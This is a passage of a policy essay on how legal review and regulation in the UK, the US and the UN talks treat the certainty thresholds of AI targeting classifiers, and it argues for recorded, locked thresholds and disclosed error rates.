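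Sari and Evans point out that an honest and reasonable mistake doesn't violate the legal duties that apply to planning an attack. A ministry that sets a threshold of 95% can therefore foresee mistaken deaths for which no individual is legally at fault, even though someone chose to accept them. The government should have to disclose the error rate it accepted, count the deaths that occur and compensate the families, whether or not anyone broke the law.

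### Weapons reviews and early requirements for industry

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention thresholds, but a reviewer should examine them because a weapon that is lawful with a threshold of 0.95 may not be lawful at 0.60. Approving the weapon only at 0.95 or above sets a minimum, but if the approval doesn't specify a setting, a unit could later lower the threshold far below anything the reviewer considered.

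The duty also has gaps. Sari and Evans explain that it doesn't apply when a company develops a weapon independently of any government, as is increasingly common. It doesn't stop a state from building or owning a system it couldn't lawfully use. It also may not cover decision-support software, because in their view software that only informs a commander's decision is neither a weapon nor a means or method of attack. Such software could count as a method if its recommendations went straight to a weapon without a human decision. A threshold that determines which of thousands of people an analyst sees could therefore go unreviewed, even when the analyst spends only 20 seconds on each.

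Sari and Evans propose that the British Ministry of Defence work out what its legal obligations require of AI systems, then give companies detailed requirements early in development. Otherwise, they argue, the ministry may have to choose between an expensive redesign and a system that might break the law. The ministry's current guidance devotes almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and three to law.

A ministry that followed this advice could require every targeting classifier to have an adjustable and recorded threshold, published error counts at several settings, and a lock that prevents anyone from going below the floor. Giving companies a list of numbers would not be enough because, as Sari and Evans say, nobody can identify in advance all the circumstances a system may face. Companies can build these features fairly cheaply at the start, before the ministry has settled the exact floor. Adding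 them to finished software may be much harder, especially if the developer kept the final labels but not the scores.

### American rules

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that Liang notes has lacked a clear definition. The directive sets no minimum certainty for identifying a target. Some autonomous weapons also need a review by senior officials, but according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one.

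On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). No revised version had appeared publicly by early December, three months after the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Either would undermine divided authority over the threshold, which depends on measured error rates and on commanders who can act on them.

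The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on systems in which AI would initiate actions while people monitor them. The doctrine states that relying on AI alone requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but this does not establish who sets the threshold for what the human sees.

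Congress has considered stricter rules. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would require autonomous weapons and military AI systems to keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets. Those records would be incomplete without the threshold, so this is the American proposal that comes closest to a rule about thresholds. As Liang reports, the draft would also create a central database of failures and near misses, and would put the Pentagon's operational test office in charge of checking that systems work in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Without enough testers, the Pentagon could learn from the records which threshold a unit used and still not know how many mistakes to expect at that threshold.

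The House committee's version is less specific, but it would fill an important gap by directing the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Lawmakers are concerned about AI that generates target lists, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which describes the proposal. Software such as Maven could then come under the same policy as autonomous weapons. Committee approval did not make either version law.

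### The UN talks

International talks have focused on autonomous weapons, so they would leave out most decision-support systems. Government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have been drafting a document known as the rolling text. Its 2025 version called for context-appropriate human judgement and control, and for limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration, but set no numerical standard of certainty.

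In November 2026, the convention's 128 member states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and under the convention any single state can block a proposal. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty and pointed out that in the previous month 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument.

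States that can't agree on whether an instrument should be binding are unlikely to agree that an attacker must be 95% certain. A shared number would also be hard to apply, because two countries' classifiers may give the same vehicle different scores. A more realistic provision would require each state to set its own floor, test its systems against it and keep records that investigators can examine after a strike. Governments could start doing this under national rules before the two years are over.
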